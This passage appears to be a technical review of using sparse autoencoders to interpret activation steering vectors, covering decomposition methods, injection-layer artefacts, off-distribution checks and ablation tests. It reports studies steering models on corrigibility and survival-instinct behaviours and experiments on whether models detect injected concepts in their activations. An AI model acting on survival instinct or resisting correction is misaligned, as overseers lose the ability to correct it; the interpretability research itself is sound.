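Results on real vectors are mixed. In a small test on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, gradient pursuit found a combination of two features that worked at least as well as the original refusal vector. The method did worse on task vectors from Gemma 1 2B, which Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. To make a task vector, you show the model examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and average its activations at the arrows. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model give opposites. With a target of 5 or 20 features, gradient pursuit did not preserve the task vectors' effect. An earlier post on the project, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, reports that in some cases the first 30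 or so features gradient pursuit picked were dense, meaning active on a large share of all text.

Task vectors may be harder to decompose than corrigibility vectors. A task vector is an average, so it still contains the default components, and the algorithm may use up its limited number of features on them. A corrigibility vector is a mean difference, and the subtraction removes most of these components.

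### Subtracting the readouts

Mayne and colleagues instead proposed encoding the activations from both sets of prompts and subtracting the average readouts, as in the third row of the toy table. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. The thresholds apply before the subtraction, so a feature inactive on both prompts gets a zero.

You can check the result by decoding it. The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

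W_dec (f̄₊ − f̄₋) = v − (ē₊ − ē₋)

where f̄₊ and f̄₋ are the average readouts for the positive and negative prompts, and ē₊ and ē₋ are the average reconstruction errors. The decomposition therefore misses exactly the difference between the average errors. Mayne and colleagues note that using two encodings increases the possible impact of SAE error. This matters because the steering vector is short, so an error that is small next to an activation can be large next to the vector. Averaging over 290 pairs reduces random errors by a factor of about 17, but it doesn't reduce an error that consistently accompanies the behaviour. A cosine similarity well below 1 between the decoded difference and v means that the feature list leaves out a substantial part of the vector.

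In Google DeepMind's April 2024 update, Conmy and Nanda had already tried this on GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model from OpenAI. Their wedding vector was the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They measured how often the steered model used wedding words and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. Subtracting the SAE reconstructions of the two activations gave a vector with a noticeably worse trade-off than the original at medium strengths, but a slightly better one at low and high strengths. They had only one pair of prompts, so the errors could not average out, and most of the features in their SAE were never active.

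Choosing features by their apparent meaning worked even less well. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the interpretable features from the positive prompt, the result was clearly worse than the original vector. Including the top three or five features that were active only on the negative prompt drastically improved a related reconstruction. The top three seemed to correspond to the word "constantly" in the negative prompt, and the researchers didn't know why subtracting them mattered so much.

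A feature list was more useful for editing the original vector. Conmy and Nanda had padded the shorter prompt with spaces, and the vector's SAE decomposition included two strong features for spaces. Removing those two directions from the original vector improved the steering. The rest of the vector stayed intact, so the SAE's reconstruction error didn't matter.

### How the subtraction has fared since

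By 2026, subtracting readouts had become a common way to build steering vectors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* describes it as the usual approach, with both positive and negative features. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) ranks features by the difference but keeps only those with the largest positive values, so the negative ones are again missing.

*Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* contains the most direct comparison with ordinary steering vectors. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) built vectors from contrasting prompts in the feature space of Gemma 2 and found that these steered "on par with" ordinary ones. This result is consistent with the subtraction capturing what matters in the original vector. But two vectors can have equally strong effects for different reasons, so it also helps to compare their directions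 and side effects.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, found that the raw difference needed a lot of filtering. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they removed features that were active on more than 1% of tokens, because these dominated the difference without being specific to the behaviour. They also removed features that were most active on the start-of-text token, and kept only the largest positive and negative values among the rest. Finally, to find a vector with the desired effects, they used a linear model that predicts how a steering vector will change SAE features.

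They scored each method by multiplying a rating for behaviour by one for coherence, both between 0 and 1. Averaged over nine steering goals, their method scored 0.47 on the 2B model, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary mean difference. On the 9B model, the scores were 0.40 and 0.27. Much of this gain comes from the linear model, because it scored 0.37 on the 2B model and 0.35 on the 9B model with a single hand-picked feature. On the 9B model, the ordinary mean difference did better than their method on four of the nine goals.

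With few prompts, most of the features in the difference can be irrelevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used 50 pairs per behaviour, including corrigibility, on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They subtracted the readouts, kept the positive differences and had GPT-4o-mini judge from each feature's label whether it was relevant. By this measure, 93.6% of the features were noise, and the list included only 42.2% of the relevant features in the SAE. They then subtracted the noise features from the original steering vector and added relevant ones that the prompts had missed. These are the success rates on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour:

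| Method | Sycophancy | Corrigibility | Hallucination | Myopic reward | Survival instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 88% | 2% | 24% | 72% |
| Selected SAE features | 4% | 86% | 6% | 26% | 74% |
| Mean difference | 20% | 86% | 10% | 34% | 78% |
| Refined mean difference | 34% | 98% | 18% | 44% | 88% |

Steering with selected SAE features, an existing method, had almost no effect, while using the SAE to edit the original vector gave the best results. This agrees with the wedding experiment. The researchers tuned the editing method's settings separately for each behaviour, which may explain part of its advantage. The 93.6% figure is also uncertain, because a feature with an irrelevant label may still affect the output.

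Zhao, Wu and colleagues also keep more of the original information in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They encode both groups, scale up the features that best separate them, and rebuild the activations before taking the difference. This raised steering success rates by 4–16%.

To interpret a vector rather than improve it, you would want the unfiltered difference, with both its positive and negative values. You can then steer with the decoded difference and with v on the same prompts, and see whether the behaviour and side effects match. If a heavily filtered or optimised vector steers well, that is much weaker evidence about what the original vector contained.

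### Optimising the coefficients

Kharlapenko and colleagues had more success with a method they call task vector cleaning. It starts from the encoder's readout of the task vector and adjusts the coefficients θ to minimise

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

Here L is the model's loss on the task when steered with the vector that θ describes, and the second term penalises the total size of the coefficients. Across several Gemma models and SAEs, this method removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss. Many of the remaining features were interpretable. For example, a feature for opposites was active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second opposite. Steering with single features usually improved the matching task without affecting unrelated tasks.

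The method is good at finding features that can produce a behaviour, but they don't necessarily explain the original vector, because the loss has no term for staying close to it. In *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, the cleaned vectors performed better than the originals and worked at earlier layers, where the originals had failed. The researchers rate the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The method also starts from the encoder's readout of the vector, which could be a problem for a corrigibility vector. The readout would consist mostly of the encoder's bias and would give a suppressed feature such as 14004 a coefficient of zero. When the researchers started from random coefficients, the method didn't work.

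Cleaning worked better with SAEs that had a higher target L0. Similarly, Smith found that with gradient pursuit on a one-layer model, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 gave the best reconstructions even when the algorithm could use only a few features. An SAE with an L0 above the 30 to 60 recommended for reading activations may therefore be worth trying.

### Training an SAE on differences

If the problem is that SAEs are trained on activations, one could be trained on steering vectors instead. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in the negative texts and took the difference. They trained a small SAE on these differences, with no decoder bias and without centring the data. Its coefficients still can't be negative, but it can learn a separate feature for a common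 way of suppressing something.

To name the entries, they steered the model with each direction and had a language model describe how the answers changed, so the labels describe effects rather than the texts that activate each entry. In a vector for unsafe answers, they found components related to refusal, and removing only those components changed the model's behaviour.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Hiramatsu and colleagues used 8,192 prompts with responses for each group and took a difference at every response token, whereas 290 pairs read only at the answer letter would give 290 differences. The new dictionary is also separate from Gemma Scope, so you can't look up its entries on Neuronpedia or compare them directly with a readout from the steered model.

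### When the prompt changes the answer

A steering vector may not have a single correct decomposition. Mayne and colleagues raise the possibility that its interpretation depends on the activation you add it to, and the toy SAE shows how this could happen. Adding (−3, 0, 0) to (3, 2, 0.4) lowers feature 1 from 3 to zero and changes no other feature. Adding the same vector to (0, 2, 0.4), where feature 1 is already zero, raises feature 4 from zero to 2.12.

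For the corrigibility vector, this would mean that feature 3517 is misleading as a description on prompts where feature 14004 is active but could be accurate on others. Subtracting the readouts gives the interpretation that fits the prompts used to make the vector. If you steer the model on very different prompts, you need to encode the steered activations to see which features the vector changes there.

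## Reading features while the model is being steered

Encoding a steered activation is safer than encoding a bare steering vector because the steered activation still contains everything in an ordinary one. But at the injection layer, many of the newly active features result from the encoder's weights alone and would appear even if the model stopped running there.

### The injection layer

Let u_j be the encoder weights of feature j, which form one row of W_enc. On an unsteered activation h, the feature's score is u_j · h + b_j, where b_j is its bias. With steering, the score becomes

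u_j · (h + c d) + b_j = (u_j · h + b_j) + c (u_j · d)

The last term depends only on the steering strength and on the overlap between the feature's encoder weights and the steering direction. For an illustration, suppose the strength is 50 and every threshold is 10:

| Feature | Overlap with d | Score before | Change | Score after | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steered feature | 0.9 | 0 | +45 | 45 | 0 → 45 |
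| A second feature | 0.15 | 4 | +7.5 | 11.5 | 0 → 11.5 |
| A third feature | −0.1 | 14 | −5 | 9 | 14 → 0 |

The two readouts differ before the model has computed anything from the vector. The second feature turns on and the third turns off, but the second feature's activation shows only that its encoder weights overlap slightly with d. If that feature were labeled "insincere praise", you might mistake its activation for a discovery about the model.

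Small overlaps between the steering direction and the encoder weights are enough to make some features look active, because there are so many features and the steering strengths are so large. If an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had encoder weights of length one pointing in random directions, steering at a strength of 400 would typically change a feature's score by about 8 (an overlap of about 0.02), and the largest change among 16,384 features would be about 33. Steering along a random direction therefore also produces a list of "activated" features.

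Steering affects some features more than others. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) approximates how a small push changes p, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The change in p is proportional to p(1 − p) times the feature's overlap with the steering direction. With equal overlaps, p changes about 25 times as fast for a feature active on half of all tokens as for one active on 1%. Common features often have vague labels, so the first changes in a readout may be among the hardest to interpret.

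If you steer at only one layer and keep the text fixed, this arithmetic accounts for the whole change. The layers up to the injection point never receive the vector, at the current token or any earlier one, so the steered activation is exactly h + c d. You can predict its readout by adding c W_enc d to the unsteered scores and applying the thresholds. If the actual readout differs by more than rounding error, there is probably a bug, such as code that reads the stream before adding the vector. This makes the injection layer a good place to test your code, but you have to read at a later layer to learn what the model did with the vector.

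### Later layers

At a layer m above the injection layer, with the text still fixed, the steered and unsteered streams differ by

Δ_m = c d + (changes in what the layers in between wrote)

The readout at layer m combines the steering vector itself, which the encoder detects, and the model's response to it. You can separate the two by adding the vector c d to the unsteered activation at layer m and encoding the result. This control gives the readout you would get if the layers in between had passed the vector along unchanged and not responded to it. Any feature that is active in the steered run but not in the control comes from the model's response.

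The model's response can be larger than the steering vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tracked Δ through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using vectors for concepts such as "bridge" and "justice". They had fine-tuned the model to report when someone injected a concept and to name it, so their main results are about a modified model. The fine-tuned model detected 90.8% of concepts that were not in its training data, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

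They injected each vector at layer 28 of 42, at the last token of the prompt. They also averaged Δ at layer 41 over the training concepts to get one shared direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between Δ and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

By then, Δ no longer pointed mainly along the injected vector. Their cosine similarity was 0.44, so the part of Δ at right angles to the vector was about twice as long as the part along it. An affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant, predicted Δ much better. Fitted to 140 concepts, it reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 on 28 new ones. Predicting the same Δ for every concept scored only 0.31. That score is hard to reconcile with the rise to 0.75, because the best constant prediction is the average Δ, which is the shared direction.

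To test which part mattered, Fonseca Rivera and Africa skipped the layers in between and added vectors directly at layer 41. When they added the affine map's prediction, the model reported an injection with probability 0.50, the same as under ordinary steering. The probability was 0.33 with the original concept vector and 0.31 with random noise. Looking only for the injected direction at layer 41 would therefore have missed most of what produced the behaviour.

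The original chat model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way. With the fine-tuning switched off, an affine map predicted Δ with a cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned model in the same analysis. But adding these predictions to the fine-tuned model did not make it report an injection, so the two models seem to map the vectors to different directions. The convergence on one direction may well come from training the model to give the same kind of answer for every concept.

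There is evidence of similar changes in models that were not trained to detect steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors for different layers and found that the effect of an early layer's vector does not simply turn into a later layer's vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that directions for the same property in distant layers are nearly at right angles to each other. The one exception kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

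*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared a layer-28 feature in Gemma 2 9B with the most similar features in other layers, and found that similarity fell with distance from layer 28. But adding the layer-28 direction at an earlier layer steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The added vector probably stays in the residual stream until it reaches the layers that can use it. The model may represent the same concept differently at the earlier layer, so that layer's SAE may have no feature for the added direction.

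You can't follow a feature to later layers by its number, and matching decoder directions works only between nearby layers. If you inject at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and read at layers 22 and 29, it is better to run a separate contrastive search on unsteered activations at each reading layer, and to fix the list of features before looking at the steered activations.

The effect of a weak vector on later features is roughly linear. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the approximation

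change in feature j ≈ c (g_j · d)

where g_j is the gradient of the later feature's activation with respect to the stream at the injection layer. With JumpReLU, this gradient is zero for any inactive feature, so the formula never predicts that a new feature will appear. Using the gradient of the score instead avoids this.

Duan steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 with 300 features, one at a time, and measured the side effects on a set of common features at layer 16. Statistics computed before steering predicted side effects less well in Gemma than in the other three models. This may be partly because Duan used a strength of 1.0 everywhere, which pushes Gemma far less than Llama. For the same reason, the results may not apply to strengths in the hundreds.

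*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's effects can also depend on the context. If steering raises a later feature on half of your prompts and lowers it on the rest, the average change could be close to zero, so individual prompts are worth checking before you average.

### Rereading the steered text

Rereading leaves the vector out by passing the steered model's answer back through the unsteered model. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this for every feature in a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each one, they:

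1. added its decoder direction at layer 12 and generated 896 continuations of 32 tokens, at a strength chosen to raise the model's prediction loss by 0.5;
2. passed the continuations through the unsteered model and encoded the activations at layer 12;
3. averaged the activations over all tokens and subtracted the average for continuations written without steering.

They call the result the feature's effects:

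y = mean of f(x) on steered text − mean of f(x) on unsteered text

One feature responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote the digits of years. The features most affected included those for the number two (1.38), a space before a number (1.31) and the last digit of a year (0.98), but not the month feature itself. A readout at layer 12 during steering would probably have put the month feature near the top, because the feature's encoder would have detected its own decoder direction. Chalnev and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they found other cases where steering with one feature had sensible effects on different features. For example, steering with a feature for "say" increased a feature for "hello".

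The largest effect in the month example was much less informative. Feature 6810, which is active on 45% of tokens, rose by 4.58, more than three times as much as any other feature. Its label is "no clear pattern" in one of the paper's tables and "mostly copyright licenses" in another. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation, as in Cohen's d, would reduce the influence of features like this.

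Rereading measures how steering changed the text, including changes that follow from the model's own earlier words. For example, once the model has written "20", more digits are likely with or without the steering vector. Rereading can't detect an internal change that left the words the same. The measurements also cover only the first 32 tokens from a base model, so they could miss a persona that takes several paragraphs to develop in a chat model.

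Even mild steering can leave a clear trace in the text. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) used steering as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies machine-written text. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward grammatical structures such as the passive voice, then ran the finished text through the unsteered model and projected its activations onto the steering directions. This identified every watermarked text, with an expected false positive rate of about 2.3%. The method generates up to four versions of each text and keeps the first that passes the detection threshold, which makes detection easier.

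Replacing or deleting words did not remove the signal, but paraphrasing that restructured the sentences could, so the signal was in the text itself. If you steer only the first paragraph and the steered feature is still active in the third, the text already written may be enough to explain the activation.

Harel-Canada and Sahai also warn against encoding an average of many activations. Such an average is unlike the single-token activations in the SAE's training data, so encoding it can give misleading features. Encoding each token separately and then averaging the feature activations avoids this problem.

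### Steering toward chosen effects

Chalnev and colleagues also used rereading to build better steering vectors, a method they call SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS). They measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a wider SAE and fitted a linear model,

ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector and ŷ is its predicted effect on every feature. The column M_j is the direction that should raise feature j the most for its length. The targeted vector is

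s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − M b / ‖M b‖

scaled to length one. The bias b contains the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every steering vector. Its largest entries belong mostly to very common features, including some for the start-of-text token and one for repeated patterns. Subtracting M b is meant to push against these general side effects.

They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings and London. A language model rated how well each text covered the topic and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two. These are the averages at the best strength for each topic:

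| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE-TS | 0.36 | 0.34 |

SAE-TS improved most over the decoder direction for London on the 2B model, from 0.01 to 0.54. Its advantage was less consistent on the 9B model, where the mean difference beat it on four topics and roughly tied with it on a fifth.

Some of the gain in coherence may come from the rating method. Steering with the bias correction alone raised the coherence rating of the 2B model's text from about 0.64 to 0.72, but it also filled the text with proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the rater may have given higher scores to text with names in it.

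The linear model can also help interpret a vector, because it predicts, without generating any text, how the vector will change the output. For a corrigibility vector, these predictions would complement a decomposition of the vector's contents. This would require refitting the linear model on a chat version of Gemma, with longer answers.

### Separating the vector from the text

During an ordinary steered run, both the vector and the words differ from the unsteered run. You can separate their effects by recording one answer from the steered model and one from the unsteered model, then running each answer through the model with and without steering. The model doesn't generate anything in these runs, so the tokens stay fixed. Suppose the average activation of a praise feature at a later layer is:

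| | Unsteered text | Steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 2 | 12 |
| Steering on | 5 | 17 |

The usual comparison is between 17 and 2, a difference of 15. Of this, 10 comes from the text (12 − 2) and 5 from adding the vector while the model processes that text (17 − 12). The vector raises the feature less on the unsteered text (5 − 2 = 3) than on text that is already flattering. You could equally split the 15 into 3 for the vector and 12 for the text (17 − 5), so it is best to report all four numbers.

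At the injection layer, the vector changes each score by c (u_j · d) on both texts, so its effects on the two can differ only because of the thresholds. At later layers, they can also differ because of how the model combined the vector with the words.

A few details can spoil the comparison:

- Save the token numbers as well as the text, because tokenizing the text again can split it differently.
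- Use the same chat format as in the original run, and steer the same positions.
- Cut the two answers to the same length before averaging, since reconstruction error rises over the first few tokens.

You can compare the model's features token by token with steering on and off, but the two texts contain different words, so you need many answers.

Two of the four runs also pair a model with text it would have been unlikely to write. Some features may respond to this mismatch, for example because the next word is unexpected. Repeating the comparison on text from a third source, such as another language model, would help, because an effect of the steering vector that appears on all three texts is unlikely to come from one particular mismatch.

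Morise ran a version of the fixed-text comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. The model processed prepared questions one token at a time, and for a single step Morise added a layer 16 vector designed to make the model ask a particular type of question. Morise then compared how often each SAE feature was active in the steered model with how often it was active on real questions of that type. As the vector's strength increased, the difference shrank and then grew. The strength that gave the smallest difference was similar at all five layers tested, from 16 to 31.

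The shift toward the target therefore reached layer 31 without any contribution from the text. But the steering vector was still in the residual stream and could account for part of this result. Adding the same vector to unsteered activations at the later layers would have shown how large that part was.

Morise also concludes that little of the change carries over to the next token, so steering has to continue throughout an answer. The experiment can't support this because it measured the next token only at layer 16. When the text is fixed, layers up to the injection layer never receive the vector, so nothing could have carried over there. Later layers could still pass information forward through attention. The prefilling control in the steering-resistance study, covered in the next section, also fixes the words to isolate the vector's effect.

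### Off-distribution activations

Strong steering can produce activations very different from any the SAE was trained on. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared steering vectors with the natural change in activations when a prompt's examples of a task are correct rather than scrambled. Vectors that made the models perform the task were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The same vectors had little effect when shortened to the natural size.

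The experimenters chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. But an activation can evidently steer a model into translating, for example, even if the model wouldn't produce that activation when translating normally. The features read from the activation may then be a poor description of how the model translates.

Guo and colleagues report that nearly all of a typical steering vector lies outside the directions along which activations varied in their prompts. This is weak evidence that steering is off-distribution, because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary along no more than ten directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any vector would have given the same result.

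The three basic checks are reconstruction error, L0 and the length of the activation vector. Each needs a baseline from the unsteered model on the same text, because unusual text can change them without any steering. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) added typos to stories and ran them through a small model trained on clean text. With a typo in every word, the number of different active features rose by nearly 30%. Typos also increased this number in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos.

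Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and feature activity into one score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ f_i(x) log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and p_i is the share of training tokens on which it is active. Rarer features get more weight. A feature active on one token in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, while one active on half of all tokens has a weight of zero.

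The score would need some changes for steering experiments on Gemma. Feature activations in these experiments can be in the hundreds, which would make the second term far larger than the first, so you would have to divide each activation by a typical value for that feature. You would also have to leave out the steered feature, because turning it up automatically raises the score. Suresh and colleagues tested the score on typos and jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training), so there is no established cutoff for steered activations.

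Each basic check can also miss a problem:

- **Reconstruction error.** If you steer along an SAE's own decoder direction, the SAE can usually rebuild what you added. In the toy SAE, adding 50 along feature 1 turns (3, 2, 0.4) into (53, 2, 0.4). The reconstruction is (53, 2, 0), so the error is still 0.4, even if ordinary text never raises feature 1 above 5. You should therefore compare the steered feature's activation with its normal range too.
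- **L0.** A normal L0 can hide a large change in which features are active. If 20 of 50 features disappear and 20 new ones appear, L0 is still 50. It is more informative to count how many of the original features remain. At the injection layer with fixed text, the original activation is still fully present, so any loss there comes from interference between the vector and the encoder.
- **Length.** *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that two steering methods that both preserve the vector's length had different effects on the quality of the output. The angle doesn't settle the matter either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Qwen model with one feature, three features together and random directions, all with a norm ratio of about 1.5 and a cosine of 0.64. The three features together filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared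 with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can be misleading during steering because the steering vector can inflate its denominator. Suppose the unsteered activations have a variance of 160,000 and a squared error of 32,000, so the FVU is 0.20. Adding a vector of length 400 at every token then raises the squared error to 48,000. The FVU rises to 0.30 if you measure variance around the steered average. But if you keep using the unsteered average, the denominator doubles and the FVU falls to 0.15, even though the error has grown by half. Dividing both errors by the unsteered variance avoids this problem.

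You can also check the text itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how improbable each steered answer is under the unsteered model and compares it with the model's unsteered answers. A high value can mean the text has broken down, but so can a low one, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, standard tests for loops and answer length found no problems in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Counting distinct words is an easy way to detect this.

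We know less about how quickly SAE readouts become unreliable as these measures worsen. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that strong clamping pushed the model out of its normal operating range with every SAE method tested, but this is evidence about the model's output, not the readout's accuracy. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the decline by assuming that activations become less valid as they move away from the normal range, so it doesn't independently test that assumption.

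The most relevant evidence that reconstruction error can serve as a warning comes from an image experiment. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steered CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and proposes switching the steering off when the reconstruction error, measured by FVU, is too high. Without this rule, steering substantially reduced accuracy on some sets of images that the SAE reconstructed badly, including one of aircraft. The same rule might work for Gemma, but someone would have to find the right cutoff.

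You can read the model's features at several steering strengths, starting well below the one that changes its behaviour most. A readout is more credible if the feature rises gradually while the reconstruction error and the retained features still look normal. A feature that first appears at a strength where the SAE has already lost half of the text's original features may just be an encoder error.

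## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour it accompanies

A feature that becomes more active whenever a steered model behaves differently may be causing the behaviour, or it may only be responding to something else that steering changed, such as the text. Researchers can find out which by changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, as they did in three recent experiments. In two of them, a Gemma 3 model had to report whether someone had steered it. In the third, a steered Llama model interrupted itself to correct its answer. The effect of removing the features ranged from nothing measurable to a loss of about three quarters of the behaviour.

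### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes a feature's contribution from a steered run. If the behaviour becomes rarer, it depended at least partly on the feature. A sufficiency test sets the feature to its steered activation in an unsteered run. If the behaviour appears, the feature can produce it without the other changes that steering makes. Both tests can set the feature to a target value using the error-preserving clamping edit described earlier.

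In a necessity test, the experimenter sets the feature to zero or to its value in an unsteered run on the same tokens. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter sets it to a chosen value (clamping) or to its value in a steered run (patching).

Setting a feature to zero instead of its unsteered value can reverse the result of a necessity test. Suppose a feature's activation is 3,000 without steering and 1,000 with it, and this drop causes the behaviour. Resetting the feature to 3,000 should stop the behaviour. Zeroing it extends the drop, so the behaviour would continue and you would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Zeroing also removes whatever the feature contributes to ordinary text, so resetting is usually the better test of what steering changed.

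A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose steering turns on two features, A and B, which each add 2 to a total, and the model answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | Steered (total 4) | Steered, A removed (total 2) | Unsteered, A added (total 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 1, A is sufficient but unnecessary, because B alone is enough. With a threshold of 3, A is necessary but insufficient. In a real model, each test usually changes how often the behaviour occurs.

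An ablation can change behaviour just because it is a large edit, so the most important control is to ablate other features in the same way. These should be active about as often and as strongly as the features under test. Using several random sets instead of one shows how much the effect varies. It also helps to run the ablation on ordinary questions without steering. If fluency or accuracy falls there too, the edit may have damaged the model in general.

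A test that finds no effect needs a positive control, meaning an edit that ought to work. One option is to subtract the steering vector at the layer where you plan to ablate. If the behaviour survives that, earlier layers have already computed much of what produces it, and removing a few features at that layer is unlikely to stop it. You also need about 350 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behaviour's rate from 70% to 60% at the 5% significance level.

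### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

Both Gemma experiments use concept injection. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, steers it with a vector for a concept such as bread, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, with almost no false reports.

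Concept injection makes it easier to test causes because the experimenter knows which trials include a vector. But when a model says "yes" to being asked whether it detects an injection, there can be several explanations. Steering may make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. In earlier work that Macar and colleagues cite, steering Mistral 22B shifted its answers towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can notice an anomaly they can't identify, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

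In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no vector, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the prompted trials from trials with a vector. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result but also failed this three-way test.

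Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They point out that even a simple rule, such as reporting tampering whenever an activation vector is too long, could detect injections reliably. A feature that causes a "yes" in these experiments may therefore be part of a general response to odd inputs, so the experiments alone don't justify labelling it "awareness of steering".

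### Eleven features in Gemma 3 4B

In a blog post, one researcher described injecting four concepts into the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, at four layers and four strengths, and reading the activations with a 262k-feature SAE at layer 22. They found eleven features that were much more active in trials where the model detected the injection than in trials where it missed it. The features' labels concerned self-monitoring, emotional experience and hedging, which seemed to fit the task well.

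To test whether the features were necessary for detection, the researcher injected the concepts at layer 20 and zeroed all eleven features at layer 22. The model reported an injection on 75% of 80 trials, compared with 70% without the ablation. To test whether the features were sufficient, the researcher clamped them at their average values from successful detections but injected nothing. The model reported an injection on 35% of 80 trials, compared with 48.9% of ordinary trials without an injection. The researcher concluded that the features accompany detection but don't cause it.

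The experiment had too few trials to measure the effect of the ablation precisely. The researcher doesn't give the number of baseline trials, but the p-value of 0.66 suggests that there were only about 40. Fisher's exact test gives 0.66 when 60 detections in 80 trials are compared with 28 in 40, but about 0.60 when they are compared with 56 in 80. With 40 baseline trials, the 95% margin of error for the difference between 75% and 70% is about 17 percentage points, so the true effect of the ablation could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 22. Even with 80 baseline trials, the margin would be about 14 points.

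The high rate of false reports is a bigger problem. If the model would have said "yes" on 48.9% of trials without injection, only about 21 of the 70 percentage points reflect the injection. The ablation result is good evidence that the eleven features weren't responsible for all of those 21 points, but they could have been responsible for half. *Introspection or Entropy*, which tests concept injection in five families of open models including Gemma, subtracts the rate of false reports from the rate at which a model both detects an injection and names the concept.

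False reports also affect the search for features. If the same estimate holds, the model would have said "yes" anyway in about 70% of the successful trials at the ablation setting. The search may therefore have found features for saying "yes" rather than for detecting a vector. If the readouts included tokens from the answer, some features could also be responding only to its wording, which would explain the hedging features.

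False reports fell when the features were clamped, which is odd because these features were supposed to promote detection. Clamping might have disrupted the model more generally. Clamping eleven random features at similar values could test this.

Even a precise null result would leave several possibilities open:

- **Redundancy.** Other features at layer 22 may carry the same information, especially in a wide SAE that splits concepts finely. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call the Hydra effect.
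- **Other layers and positions.** The injected vector was still in the residual stream after the ablation, so layers above 22 could respond to it themselves. The researcher also edited only the last token position at each step, so attention could still draw on the features at earlier positions.
- **Missing features.** The search looked for features that were more active when the model detected an injection. It would have missed any feature that the injection suppresses, and zeroing would have been the wrong test for such a feature. Some of the relevant information may also be in the reconstruction error, which this kind of ablation preserves.

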